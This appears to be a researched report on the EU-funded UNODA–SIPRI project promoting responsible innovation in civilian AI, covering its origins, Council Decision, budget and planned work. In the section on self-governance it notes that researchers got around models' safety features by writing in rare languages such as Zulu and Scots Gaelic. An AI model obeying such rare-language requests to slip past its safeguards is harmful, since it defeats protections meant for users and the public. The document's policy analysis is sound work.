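# The UNODA–SIPRI project on responsible innovation in AI: origins, EU mandate and funding

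## The two organisations and their earlier work, 2020 to 2022

*Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security* was an education and outreach project that the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) ran with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) from 2023 to 2026. The European Union funded it through a Council Decision of November 2022, which set aside EUR 1,782,285.71 under the Common Foreign and Security Policy (CFSP). The project was for students, teachers, researchers, engineers and companies working on civilian AI. UNODA and SIPRI wanted them to understand how others could misuse their work and to help prevent it.

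UNODA is a department of the UN Secretariat that supports governments in disarmament talks and runs education programmes on disarmament. SIPRI, founded in 1966, is an independent research institute that studies armaments, conflict and arms control. UNODA could bring contacts with governments and the standing to invite people from almost any country, and SIPRI could bring research on military AI. Charles Ovink of UNODA and Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI were involved in most of the early work. Ovink, a political affairs officer, was a contact for all of UNODA's workshops on the subject between 2020 and 2022. Boulanin, who joined SIPRI in 2014 and now directs its programme on the governance of AI, had led its research on autonomy in weapon systems.

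The High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, sent a draft of the project to the member states in October 2022. The draft, the Council of the European Union's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022), calls UNODA and SIPRI "uniquely positioned" to bring together AI specialists from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, Europe and the Americas. That wording is typical of a funding proposal, and UNODA's accounts of its earlier workshops name partners in Asia, Europe and the Americas, but none in Africa.

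### Misuse, diversion and responsible innovation

The Decision uses the words "misuse" and "diversion" without defining them. Misuse here means the harmful use of technology made for a peaceful purpose. Diversion means the passing of technology or knowledge to users or uses its makers did not intend. Both happened when Islamic State fighters in Syria got hold of recreational drones and turned them into weapons, a case the EU project's drafters cited.

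The best-known AI example comes from drug discovery. Pharmaceutical researchers use machine-learning models to predict whether a candidate drug will be poisonous, so they can discard it early. Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a generative model of this kind, which proposes new molecules, and reversed its scoring. According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the altered model rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it, and generated tens of thousands of candidate poisons in under six hours. The team worked from public data. The output included the nerve agent VX and, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, thousands of similar structures that the model predicted to be even more toxic.

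Nobody made or tested any of these molecules, so it is uncertain whether the new compounds would work as weapons. The experiment is evidence of how little effort it takes to redirect a helpful tool. It was not diversion in the strict sense, because the researchers who held the model ran the experiment themselves and published it as a warning. Diversion would have begun if the model had passed to a group that wanted nerve agents.

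Responsible innovation is the practice of looking for possible harms during research, development and release, and changing the work to reduce them. Urbina's team did some of this at release, by publishing the warning but withholding the operational detail. A team that started sooner could ask who else might want the model before building it, or limit access to the finished version. A member of Urbina's team presented the toxicity work in 2021 at a conference whose invitation, according to *Assessing emerging technologies*, often prompts speakers to think beforehand about how others could misuse their research.

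### SIPRI's report of November 2020

In his 2018 disarmament agenda, *Securing Our Common Future*, the UN Secretary-General committed to working with scientists, engineers and industry on responsible innovation. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards, 2020) examined what the approach, under its fuller name of responsible research and innovation, could do for arms control.

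They divided the risks of military AI into humanitarian risks, which concern the people war harms, and strategic risks, which concern stability between states. They traced both to the development and diffusion of the technology as well as to its use. In *Emerging AI governance for international security*, Stanley-Lockman (2021) pointed out that, in SIPRI's account, the risk of misuse begins before anyone decides to develop a system and continues through design, deployment and diffusion.

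Governments tend to step in late in that sequence. Stanley-Lockman explained why with the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change while it is young, but the need for change becomes clear only later, when change is slow and expensive. Conventional controls also work only when few states hold the knowledge or when the inputs are scarce enough to monitor, and data science meets neither condition.

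The people who design and publish AI systems know the technology and are involved from the beginning, when changes are easy to make. Through self-governance, they can look for harmful uses and alter a project in response, removing some risks before any treaty or export licence would apply. Boulanin and colleagues recommended that the arms control community reach universities and companies through two existing systems. One was the growing number of "responsible AI" initiatives, in which professional bodies, companies and others draw up principles for the ethical use of AI. The other was export control, the laws that restrict transfers of sensitive goods and knowledge abroad. Some universities and companies already run internal programmes to comply with these laws, so they have staff and procedures for asking where their work might end up. The report addressed one set of recommendations to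 companies, research institutes and universities, and another to states and regional organisations.

Self-governance is limited because it depends on goodwill. A careful developer can make a model harder to abuse, or decide against publishing a dataset, but cannot stop a determined group from building the same tool from scratch. SIPRI claimed only that preventing risks before they materialise could be, in Stanley-Lockman's summary, "a partial antidote" to the problems of modern arms control.

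SIPRI published the report ahead of an online arms control conference that the German Federal Foreign Office held on 5 and 6 November 2020. More than 200 people attended SIPRI's session there, and SIPRI listed a UNODA expert among the contributors. Ovink also spoke that year on a panel at the Stockholm Security Conference. The panel is on the project's reading list, UNODA's *Responsible AI and peace and security*. The two organisations were therefore in contact on the subject by the end of 2020, more than a year before their first joint project.

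The 2020 report by Boulanin and colleagues was about armed forces' use of AI, whereas the later EU-funded project was about the misuse of civilian AI by others. SIPRI observed in November 2025 that debate about AI and international security had for years "centred almost exclusively on military applications". UNODA had come to the subject through civilian AI.

### UNODA's workshops with students and engineers

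UNODA began its workshops nine months before SIPRI's report came out. On 4 February 2020, its regional centre for Asia and the Pacific held a session for 36 young developers and engineers at a robotics and technology festival in Kathmandu. The participants worked through two fictional scenarios, one on computer vision and one on robotics. For each, they listed possible applications, considered the implications for national and international security, and debated which concerns should come first. According to UNODA's *UNRCPD provides Responsible Innovation Workshop for machine learning and robotics engineers* (2020), the participants said they had never discussed or considered such issues in relation to their work. A competitor from Bangladesh, who had come for a robot fight, called the workshop a surprise.

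Because of the pandemic, UNODA held the next round online, as a series called Responsible Innovation for a Secure Environment (RISE) that it launched in June 2020. UNODA's *Students weigh security implications of emerging tech in new UN workshop series* (2020) traced the series to the Secretary-General's 2018 commitment. Over 30 students from three universities in Singapore joined four sessions from across Asia and the Pacific. According to UNODA's *Youth discuss how to innovate responsibly and 'secure our common future'* (2020), they mapped their disagreements on shared digital boards and debated which technological and social problems deserved priority.

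In September 2021 UNODA brought the format to the telecoms firm Vodafone, where forty young engineers and innovators attended two online workshops. They discussed who is responsible when an autonomous system makes an error, what follows when someone uses general-purpose technology for military ends, and what role an individual developer can play, according to UNODA's *Young industry practitioners discuss how to innovate responsibly* (2021).

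These three rounds reached a little over 100 people. UNODA's reports on them are short news items with no before-and-after tests or surveys, and only the Kathmandu report quotes participants. Those remarks are the most direct published evidence from these years that AI practitioners had not thought about security risks. However, they come from three dozen people at one festival, and the organisers chose which remarks to print.

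### The Korean-funded project of 2022

In 2022 UNODA and SIPRI worked together, with money from South Korea, on a project called Responsible Innovation in AI for Disarmament, Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. UNODA's *It's a wrap! A year of responsible innovation in AI for disarmament* (2022) describes it as their first global project on the subject. They wanted to promote responsible innovation as an "upstream" contribution to disarmament, one that takes effect while people are still developing a technology, and to involve more young civilian practitioners. UNODA thanked South Korea for "a generous contribution" but did not state the amount.

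The project had three parts. The first was a week of online workshops at the end of April for young AI practitioners with postgraduate training, from around the world. Experts joined them from New York University, Umeå University in Sweden, Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris and the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil. After an introduction to disarmament, the participants worked through scenarios, as earlier participants in Kathmandu and Singapore had done. On the last day, they worked in small groups, each with an expert facilitator, and used a model risk-assessment tool to identify the dangers of a given use of AI, find possible ways to reduce them, and decide whom to consult outside the development team. UNODA presented the exercise as an extension of existing civilian practice, which at the time left out disarmament and arms control risks. The discussions also covered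 standard topics in AI ethics, such as algorithmic bias and whether people can understand how a system reaches its results.

The second part was an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the world's largest technical professional organisation. It opened with the toxicity experiment. The forum account CommunityNews reposted the first paragraphs under the headline *Civilian AI Is Already Being Misused by the Bad Guys*, which the opening example does not fully support, because nobody with bad intentions took part in the experiment. According to a summary on the commentary site downes.ca, the article argued that "responsible AI" initiatives had an ethical blind spot about peace and security. To the civilian audience that UNODA had been addressing, it recommended the approach from SIPRI's 2020 report, responsible research and innovation,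 which it defined as a "transparent, interactive process by which societal actors and innovators become mutually responsible".

The third part was teaching material. UNODA and SIPRI tested it with young practitioners, then expanded it into factsheets, slide decks and animated presentations. UNODA put these on its disarmament education website. Its account of the year lists these activities but does not include findings or participant numbers, so it is hard to judge what the participants learned.

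### What passed into the EU project

The draft of October 2022, which preceded the Decision and its Annex (the project document attached to it) by about three weeks, took a good deal from this earlier work, starting with the diagnosis. The drafters wrote that people in civilian AI "remain too often unaware" of what misuse and diversion of their work could mean for international peace and security, or else hesitate to join the discussions of arms control experts. On its project page, UNODA later repeated the point almost word for word and said that "prior work" by the two organisations had "established" it. That is a strong word for the evidence UNODA had published. The diagnosis is plausible and fits the Kathmandu participants' remarks, but neither the workshop reports nor the account of the 2022 project measures how common such ignorance was.

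The second idea the drafters took from earlier work was the choice of audience. They said this work had "clearly identified" engagement with students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics as central to any effective effort. It is hard to tell whether the earlier work found this or assumed it. UNODA had designed its scenario exercises for such students by February 2020, before it had results to go on, and it did not report any comparison between students and working engineers. There is still a sensible argument for choosing students, since they have not yet settled into professional habits and a university course can reach them together. The drafters' own reason was that these students were still encountering AI in an educational setting.

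Other parts of the plan can also be traced to earlier work. The Council of the European Union's draft described responsible innovation as a "self-governance mechanism" and proposed to build on existing civilian initiatives, as SIPRI had recommended in 2020. It stated that the student workshops would build on UNODA's "smaller-scale pilot work". The IEEE, whose magazine had published the 2022 article, became a way to reach engineers. Some people from the earlier work were also involved in the project. The five current advisory board members listed by UNODA all come from the four universities that supplied experts in April 2022, one of which, Pierre and Marie Curie, is now part of Sorbonne University.

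It is less clear how the EU came to follow South Korea as funder. The drafters gave reasons for working in a European setting. The EU's discussions on responsible AI were advanced and brought different groups together, and it had expertise in disarmament, academic and business ties with other regions, and students and engineers of many nationalities. These reasons do not show who first approached whom. UNODA's account of the Korean-funded year, which it posted a month after the Council adopted the Decision, does not mention the EU.

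SIPRI's existing ties to the EU probably helped. In 2010 the Council created a network of think tanks to support its strategy against weapons of mass destruction, and SIPRI is one of the six institutes that coordinate it, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2026). SIPRI's *Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had also made a case for European leadership on a neighbouring subject, setting out what the EU and its members would gain from common principles for military AI. With that record, SIPRI probably knew which officials to talk to and what they wanted to fund. This is an inference from circumstances, and so is the idea that UNODA and SIPRI needed a larger funder once they planned three years of work instead of one.

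## The Council Decision of November 2022: money, duties and oversight

The Council, in which ministers from the member states meet, adopted the October 2022 proposal as a binding Decision 23 days later. It filled in the amount of funding and corrected some wording, but kept the roles the High Representative had proposed, with UNODA in charge of the work and the money and SIPRI in support.

### From proposal to publication

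Stefano Sannino, secretary-general of the EU's diplomatic service, signed the proposal on 26 October for the High Representative, then Josep Borrell. The European External Action Service's *Proposal of the High Representative of the Union for Foreign Affairs* (2022) already had the five articles of the final Decision, but with "[EUR XXX]" in place of the sum. Officials had probably costed the project by then, because a draft budgetary impact statement circulated the same day. Such statements set out a measure's cost and which part of the EU budget will pay for it. The Austrian parliament's public register lists this one under the title of the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision in support of the implementation of a project* (2022), but the document is restricted and the register doesn't include its text.

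The register also links the draft to the agenda for the foreign relations counsellors' meeting on 7 November. These diplomats settle the legal and financial details of foreign policy measures. By 15 November the Council of the European Union had a finished text, *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022), with the sum filled in.

The member states' ambassadors approved the project at their committee's meetings of 16 to 18 November. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2022) lists it as item 70, among the points that ambassadors approve without discussion. Two other AI files came before the committee that week and drew more attention. Germany asked for improvements to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected at length to the terms on which it would negotiate an AI convention at the Council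 of Europe, a separate human rights organisation. Nobody attached a statement to the UNODA–SIPRI project, so governments seem to have treated it as routine.

The Council adopted the Decision on 18 November, probably at that day's meeting of ministers for general affairs. Mikuláš Bek, the Czech minister for European affairs, signed it as president because Czechia held the Council's rotating presidency. It took effect the same day, and the EU published it in the Official Journal on 21 November (L 300, page 11). The journal's Polish text, the Council of the European Union's *Decyzja Rady (WPZiB) 2022/2269* (2022), has the same sum and division of roles as the text of 15 November.

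Apart from the sum, the main change between the proposal and the adopted Decision was to who had to report. The proposal called for "regular quarterly joint reports by UNODA", probably omitting SIPRI by mistake, since a joint report needs more than one contributor. The Council added SIPRI, which gave it a formal reporting duty.

The Council also narrowed the drafters' promise that the project would not enter areas within the competence of "States". Article 1 referred only to "Member States", so it protected only the powers of EU governments, even though the project was to recruit participants from every region. The Annex kept the broader wording.

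### Legal basis and policy background

The Council based the Decision on Articles 28(1) and 31(1) of the Treaty on European Union. Article 28(1) allows it to adopt decisions when the international situation requires "operational action" by the EU. Any such decision must set out its objectives, scope, means and conditions and, if necessary, its duration. The Decision's five articles follow that pattern, with objectives in Article 1, roles in Article 2, money in Article 3, reporting in Article 4 and duration in Article 5.

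Article 31(1) normally requires the Council to decide on foreign and security policy unanimously. A member state can abstain without blocking a decision, but one vote against would have stopped this one. The same article rules out legislative acts in this field. The Decision therefore committed the EU to supporting a project and placed no legal duty on people who develop AI.

In the recitals, the numbered statements of reasons before the articles, the Council cited three policies:

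- the EU's Global Strategy of 2016, in which it undertook to contribute more to collective security;
- its 2018 strategy against illicit firearms, small arms and light weapons, which included support for technology to secure such weapons and reduce the risk of diversion;
- the Commission's 2018 communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, which made "responsible AI" the guiding principle for AI research support.

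The AI communication matches the project most closely. In it, the Commission had argued that only global solutions would last because AI moves so easily across borders, which is a reason to fund work with students and engineers outside the EU. The Council also recalled the UN Secretary-General's remark at a 2019 summit that governments, industry, academia and civil society must work together on responsible innovation.

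The Council did not explain why it cited a strategy on small arms. A week later it repeated the recital almost word for word, again without explanation, in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/2320* (2022), which funded research on technologies such as semiconductors, sensors, 5G and quantum computing.

### Who was responsible for what

Article 2 made the High Representative responsible for implementing the Decision. UNODA was to do the practical work, "supported by" SIPRI, and the High Representative was to make the "necessary arrangements" with both. The Council did not specify what support SIPRI should give or what the arrangements should contain.

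Under Article 3, the Commission was to supervise spending and sign a contribution agreement with UNODA alone. This is the contract under which the EU pays out and controls the funds. UNODA had to agree to make the EU's contribution visible, in proportion to its size. The Commission was to try to sign the agreement as soon as possible. It was also to tell the Council about any difficulties and the date of signature.

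SIPRI thus had no contract with the Commission under the Decision. Any EU money for its work had to pass through UNODA, presumably under an agreement between UNODA and SIPRI. If SIPRI overspent or could not account for a cost, the Commission would have to raise the matter with UNODA.

UNODA alone answered to the Commission for the funds, but SIPRI also had to account for the work. Under Article 4, the two were to write a joint report every quarter for 36 months. The High Representative was to report to the Council on the basis of these reports, and the Commission was to supply the financial information. The Council would then evaluate the project.

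The evaluation is the weak point, because the Council was to base it on reports by the two organisations whose work it was judging. The High Representative's staff could question those reports, and the Commission could check the accounts, but the Decision does not provide for an outside evaluator or require anyone to publish the reports. The Annex does include surveys of participants before and after the educational activities, but the project team would presumably run them. The Council used nearly identical articles in Decision 2022/2320, so it was applying a standard form.

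### No published split between UNODA and SIPRI

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2022/2269* (2022) does not divide the money between the two organisations in its articles or its Annex. The Annex has headings for background, objectives, three component projects and duration, but none for a budget. It also does not assign particular activities to either organisation. The draft Annex that accompanied the High Representative's proposal to the Council refers to "the team" or "the project team", and to the networks of both organisations. The Decision therefore does not show who was to write the handbook or run the workshops.

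Some evidence suggests that UNODA led the project. It comes first in Article 2 and holds the contract. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2539* (2025), which extended the project, calls UNODA "the implementing agency" and does not mention SIPRI. This evidence concerns legal responsibility, so SIPRI could still have done half of the work or more.

The budgetary impact statement for the UNODA–SIPRI project would probably show how much SIPRI was to receive. An equivalent statement is public for the project under Decision 2022/2320, which was carried out by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research body within the UN. It is annexed to a note with a Maltese cover page, the Council of the European Union's *Deċiżjoni tal-Kunsill li tappoġġa l-implimentazzjoni ta' proġett* (2022). The statement lists every post that the EU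 would help to pay for, with the share of working time, and includes items as small as EUR 1,444 for four breakfasts in Geneva.

### The sum and its scale

The Council set the EU's funding in advance, at a "financial reference amount" of EUR 1,782,285.71, or about EUR 594,000 a year if spread evenly over 36 months. UNODA and SIPRI may have spent a different amount.

UNIDIR's project, *Unlocking Innovation: Enabling Technologies and International Security*, is a useful comparison because the Council approved it only a week later under almost the same rules. It was mainly for diplomats and policymakers, and consisted of research studies, briefings and expert discussions.

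| | UNODA–SIPRI project | UNIDIR project |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 2022/2269 | 2022/2320 |
| Adopted | 18 November 2022 | 25 November 2022 |
| EU funding | EUR 1,782,285.71 | EUR 1,234,011 |
| Term | 36 months | 24 months |
| Average per year | about EUR 594,000 | about EUR 617,000 |
| Contract with the Commission | UNODA | UNIDIR |
| Quarterly reports | UNODA and SIPRI | UNIDIR |

The UNODA–SIPRI project received 44 per cent more in total but slightly less per year, and two organisations shared the money. At UNIDIR, a quarter of the head of programme's time for two years cost EUR 113,740, or about EUR 227,000 for a full year's work. At that rate, EUR 594,000 would pay for two to three people at that level for a year, with nothing left for workshops or travel. This is only a rough guide, because junior staff cost less and SIPRI's salaries may differ from the UN's.

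Staff and general management took up EUR 945,710 of UNIDIR's budget, about 77 per cent. Studies, events and other activities came to around EUR 190,000. UNIDIR could also claim 7 per cent of its direct costs for overheads, and could use a reserve of EUR 18,237 only with the Commission's written approval. UNODA and SIPRI may have divided their budget quite differently, since they planned regional workshops with students from several continents.

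UNIDIR's money came from the EU budget line for non-proliferation and disarmament, within the budget for the Common Foreign and Security Policy. The line had EUR 23,984,346 available for new commitments in 2022, after a transfer of EUR 6 million to other uses. By 8 November the EU had used just under half of that amount. The UNODA–SIPRI project very likely drew on the same line, given its subject and legal basis. If so, it took about 7 per cent of the year's total.

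That was a substantial share for one project. The money available late in the year may also have helped the proposal win approval, but there is no direct evidence. Another Decision, available in the legal database Lexaris, later set aside EUR 1,671,615 in further EU support for UNIDIR.

### When the Decision was to expire

Under Article 5, the Decision would expire 36 months after the Commission and UNODA signed the contribution agreement, so slow contract negotiations would not use up the project's time. To prevent an unused commitment from staying open indefinitely, the Decision would lapse if they had not signed by 18 May 2023, six months after it entered into force.

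Under this rule, the Decision would expire in May 2026 at the latest, three years after the last day for signing. An earlier signature would bring the expiry forward by the same amount, so readers of the Official Journal could not work out the expiry date without the date of signature. The Commission had to give that date to the Council, but the Decision did not require it to tell the public.

The term also left little room for delay. In the Annex, UNODA and SIPRI estimated that the work would take 36 months, exactly as long as the Decision would last once the agreement was in place. If recruiting staff delayed the start, or a workshop near the end was postponed, they would have to finish the remaining work faster or ask for an extension. The Council granted an extension in December 2025 by changing the 36 months in Article 5 to 39.

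## What the project was asked to do about misuse and diversion

The Council wanted the people who build civilian AI to do more to prevent its misuse because, the Annex argues, governments would struggle to control the technology from outside. The Council made no substantive changes to the English draft of October 2022, and the Polish text in the Official Journal has the same reasoning, activities and planned numbers.

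### Why civilian AI is hard to control

Autonomous weapons were already a major concern for arms control specialists in 2022. The drafters pointed to another danger, that "irresponsible actors" would get hold of civilian AI research and use it to do harm. They thought existing arms control and diplomacy might not be enough to deal with this. They did not define "irresponsible actors" but said the phrase included malicious non-state groups, so it presumably covers some governments too.

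Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, first noted that AI is a general-purpose technology. Someone can turn a method developed for a peaceful purpose to a harmful one "relatively easily". Their example was drones for farming and photography. Many of these drones now carry software that can identify and follow people and objects, and armies and other armed groups use the same features in war.

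People misused civilian technology long before AI, as the drafters acknowledged. They gave several reasons why the problem is harder with AI:

- Algorithms and data are intangible and change quickly. Customs officers can stop a crate of equipment, but a model can cross a border as a download.
- Private companies lead the research and need to protect their proprietary algorithms.
- People with the skills to repurpose AI, and the equipment they need, can be found all over the world.

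The first reason is the strongest. The second could work in either direction, because commercial secrecy keeps inspectors out but also makes an algorithm harder to copy. The third is true of adapting an existing model, which takes modest resources, but less true of building the most advanced models. The United States restricts China's access to certain AI chips, which would make little sense if China could easily buy equivalents elsewhere.

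Finally, the drafters judged that practitioners were often unaware of these risks or reluctant to discuss them with arms control experts. UNODA and SIPRI could address both problems without new laws by teaching practitioners about the risks and bringing them together with those experts.

### The two examples: deepfakes and drones

For AI, the drafters gave the example of using generative adversarial networks to make deepfakes for disinformation campaigns. They did not cite a particular campaign. A generative adversarial network pairs one neural network that produces fake images or sounds with another that learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other improves the fakes.

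A prominent case came a year later, in the last days of Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. An AI-generated recording appeared online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss election fraud. It came out during the official silent period, when parties were not supposed to discuss the election in the media. The candidate denied it was real, but it spread widely, and a Russia-friendly rival won. According to Boulanin and colleagues, experts still disagree about whether the recording changed the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was directly involved.

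The example of deepfakes remained relevant, but the technology behind it became outdated. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days after the Council adopted the Decision, and general-purpose models soon let people without technical skills produce convincing fakes. The drafters did not mention large language models, the technology behind chatbots, although much of the later debate about misuse concerned these models.

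The other example was the Islamic State group's use of armed recreational drones in Syria. The drafters took it from what they called the "related field of robotics", so it is better evidence about civilian technology in general than about AI, but it shows how little control a manufacturer has after a sale. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, has publicly opposed any use of its products as weapons, yet fighters have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine.

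UNODA and SIPRI later asked experts to rate their concern about different misuses of AI from 0 to 5. For political uses such as deception and surveillance, 14 of 15 gave the highest score. Nine of 15 did so for cyberattacks, and only one of 14 for physical attacks. The group was small and the organisers chose its members, but their answers suggest that deepfakes were the better example.

### One objective and one limit

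In Article 1(2), the Council of the European Union gave the project a single "specific objective". This was to support greater engagement by the civilian AI community in reducing the risks that diversion and misuse pose to international peace and security. The project was to pursue it by two means:

- helping people understand how decisions about developing and sharing AI research affect the risk of diversion and misuse;
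- promoting methods and tools of responsible innovation that help keep civilian AI peaceful and help people share knowledge about it responsibly.

Under the second heading, the Council also asked for closer links between civilian work on responsible AI and intergovernmental work on disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation.

UNODA and SIPRI had the modest objective of getting people involved, which they could achieve even if misuse increased. Attendance, downloads and other signs of engagement are therefore weak evidence of whether the world became safer. The objective was still sensible, since no education project could show that it had prevented a particular attack.

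UNODA and SIPRI were to build consideration of peace and security risks into existing civilian work on responsible innovation, and to teach people about what governments were already doing. In Article 1(3), the Council stated that the activities were "not intended to establish any new standards, principles or regulation" or otherwise to enter areas within the competence of member states.

This ruled out a new code of conduct for AI developers, a certification scheme for laboratories, or draft rules on who may publish a model. UNODA and SIPRI could still teach existing rules, such as export control law, and use existing methods. The drafters named two such methods: an IEEE recommended practice for assessing how autonomous systems affect human well-being, and a checklist for trustworthy AI by an expert group that advised the European Commission.

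The boundary is less clear for practical tools. The drafters wanted the handbook to include risk-assessment templates, and a template used by enough universities and companies could in effect become a standard. The IEEE, which also writes technical standards, could have turned the project's ideas into one, but that would have been its own decision and would not have broken the limit. Article 1(3) also did not prevent the team from recommending that governments regulate, as Boulanin and colleagues later did.

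### What self-governance can prevent

The drafters relied on self-governance, and their list of podcast topics suggests what they wanted developers to do. The topics include risk assessment, export control compliance, "risk reduction by design", responsible publishing and knowing one's customers.

These measures work best while the developer still controls the model or the research. A team can leave dangerous material out of a dataset, publish a result without the code, or refuse to sell to a suspicious buyer. It can also keep a model on its own servers, where it can block harmful requests and close accounts. Boulanin and colleagues give preventive measures by industry and policymakers as one reason why AI did not seem to have a dramatic effect on the 2024 elections. Other causes also played a part, so it is hard to tell how much these measures achieved.

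Even a developer who keeps control of a model cannot prevent every misuse. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransom amounts and write threatening notes. Researchers have got around models' safety features by writing in languages that are rare in the training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Developers also have trouble predicting what people will try. Before releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models, OpenAI focused on the risks of malware and misleading political content, and was surprised when people used the models for purposes such as spam about dubious medical products.

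Developers lose most of their remaining control over their work once they publish it. They cannot recall a paper that others have read, and anyone who has downloaded a model can keep a copy and try to remove its safeguards. Developers can issue a warning or withhold the next version, but they have no practical way to stop people from using the version already released.

A public model is only one of the things an attacker needs. Biosecurity experts point out that biological weapons also take intent, money and practical skill, and that past state programmes found them neither easy nor cheap to make. Publishing a model therefore does the most damage when the model supplies what an attacker lacks. This is more likely with deepfakes, which take little beyond the model to make, than with pathogens, which take a great deal more.

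Boulanin and colleagues note that open release could help armed forces and malicious groups catch up with the leading developers, and that misuse of open-source AI has already been reported. But restricting release could increase tension between countries with and without advanced AI, and might push some of those without it towards destabilising weapons. A well-trained developer would understand this dilemma better, but would still not know which choice is safer.

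### The case against relying on volunteers

The most relevant published criticism comes from the project's own leaders, Boulanin at SIPRI and Ovink at UNODA. In November 2025, they and Jules Palayer concluded that self-governance "will not be sufficient" to deal with the risks in time. They called risk management a collective action problem. A careful company pays for testing and may lose customers to a less careful rival, while everyone shares the benefit of greater safety. They wanted governments to set minimum standards and coordinate them internationally.

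They based this partly on what companies told them. Small and medium-sized firms commonly reported that concerns about dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, were rarely a top priority. They also felt less equipped than the large AI companies to deal with these concerns. The large companies had done more, but inconsistently, and some disclosed much less than others about how they managed risk. The authors described some of their evidence on students and smaller firms as anecdotal, so it can't show how common the problem is, though the basic argument about incentives doesn't depend on it.

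Boulanin and colleagues say that OpenAI, Google and Meta are no longer reluctant to take military contracts. The researchers define misuse as a use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. By that definition, a military use that the developer welcomes is not misuse, however dangerous other people think it is. Self-governance is a poor safeguard against such uses because the developer sees no reason to prevent them.

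The drafters claimed only that responsible innovation could "help prevent and mitigate" the risks, and they expected other "governance processes" to play a role. When the project began, SIPRI's Boulanin similarly said that states could not deal with misuse on their own. He described AI developers as "a first line of defence", which implies that there should be further lines of defence.

That is a reasonable case for training developers, since someone who has never thought about misuse can't take even simple precautions. But training wouldn't stop a developer who understands the risk and releases a dangerous model anyway. Stopping them would take binding rules, which Article 1(3) kept the project from writing.

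### Educators, students and industry

The drafters divided the civilian AI community into three target groups. They wanted university teachers and curriculum developers to add the risks of diversion and misuse to the training of future practitioners, for example in courses on AI ethics. Selected students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics would learn to spot and reduce these risks during research. The team would reach industry largely through professional associations such as the IEEE, which could pass material on to engineers and bring companies together with academics and government experts. The team was also to support good uses of AI, such as early warning of conflict.

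Ovink said at the launch that the priority was the next generation of practitioners. Teachers mattered most to the scale of the project, because a lecturer who adopts the material can use it with a new class every year, while a student workshop reaches only its participants unless they pass on what they learned.

The team also had to encourage and require women's participation in all activities and remove obstacles for people with disabilities. The drafters did not set a quota or a target for the number of participants.

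### The three work packages

The Annex has three component "projects", which are easier to think of as work packages within one project. The drafters planned them as follows:

| Work package | Planned outputs |
|---|---|
| 1. Educational material | 1 handbook, about 10 podcasts, 9–10 blog posts |
| 2. Workshops for educators and students | 4 regional workshops, 1 international workshop |
| 3. Dialogue and dissemination | up to 9 expert dialogues, up to 6 private-sector roundtables, 1 final report, other events as opportunities arose |

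The handbook was to explain how decisions made during research affect the risk of misuse, introduce international law and export controls, and provide methods for assessing a technology's impact. The stated aim of UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025) closely follows this plan. The podcasts were to be based on interviews. The blog was for ideas that spanned civilian "responsible AI" and arms control, and its contributors were to reflect the range of views in the field.

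The regional workshops would combine lectures with interactive exercises for master's and doctoral students and their teachers. Each would need two universities, one in the EU and a "high-profile" one from one of four partner regions: Latin America and the Caribbean, North America, Africa, and Asia and the Pacific.

This rule ensured that every workshop mixed students from the EU with students from elsewhere, and gave the EU a visible part in each. However, it meant that African and Asian universities, for example, would meet only at the international workshop, and it left no obvious place for European countries outside the EU. The preference for high-profile universities probably favoured students who already had good access to experts. The workshops would be mainly in English, with some group work in other languages where feasible.

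At the international workshop, teachers and selected students from the participating universities would compare experiences, improve the exercises and discuss how to spread them further. They would also consider how to keep students engaged with these risks once they had jobs. The drafters hoped this would lead to a lasting network whose members could offer technical help to governments, for example in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

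The expert dialogues and company roundtables were to take place online, with two of the nine dialogues open to the public. The experts would discuss which technical trends created new risks and what the AI field could learn from biology and chemistry, where scientists have dealt with similar problems for longer. At the roundtables, companies would discuss the legal environment, their possible incentives to act, and ways to add misuse to their existing risk checks. The plan set only a maximum number of meetings for each series, so UNODA and SIPRI could hold fewer.

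### How the parts were meant to fit together

The workshops and dialogues were to be based on the educational material. The team would then use participants' feedback to improve the material, including for readers in the Global South, where language or context might otherwise limit its use. Lessons from the regional workshops would inform the international one, and the final report would combine findings from all three work packages for AI practitioners and arms control specialists.

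This made timing difficult, especially for the handbook. The team needed teaching material before the first workshop, but could not include lessons from the workshops until they were over. The drafters set no timetable beyond the overall 36 months. UNODA and SIPRI already had factsheets and slide decks from their Korean-funded project of 2022, so they could begin teaching before the handbook was ready.

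The Council of the European Union's draft includes surveys before and after the activities in the second work package to measure their effect. This was an improvement on UNODA's earlier workshops, whose published accounts include no such surveys. According to the draft, the surveys would demonstrate the "short- and long-term value" of the activities, but a questionnaire at the end of a workshop can show only what participants know or think at that point. To find out whether they later changed a research project or withheld a model, the team would have to contact them again months or years afterwards, and the draft doesn't provide for that. It also includes no equivalent surveys for podcast listeners, handbook readers or the companies at the roundtables.

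## From the 2023 launch to the extension of 2026

UNODA and SIPRI launched the project publicly in April 2023. By November 2025 they had produced almost everything in the Annex, but UNODA had struggled to bring in people from the Global South and asked for more time.

The 36-month term probably began in the last days of December 2022, before the launch. UNODA asked for an extension until 31 March 2026, and the Council of the European Union responded by setting the term at 39 months from the signing of the contribution agreement. If the Council chose 39 months to match UNODA's date, the agreement was signed near the end of December 2022.

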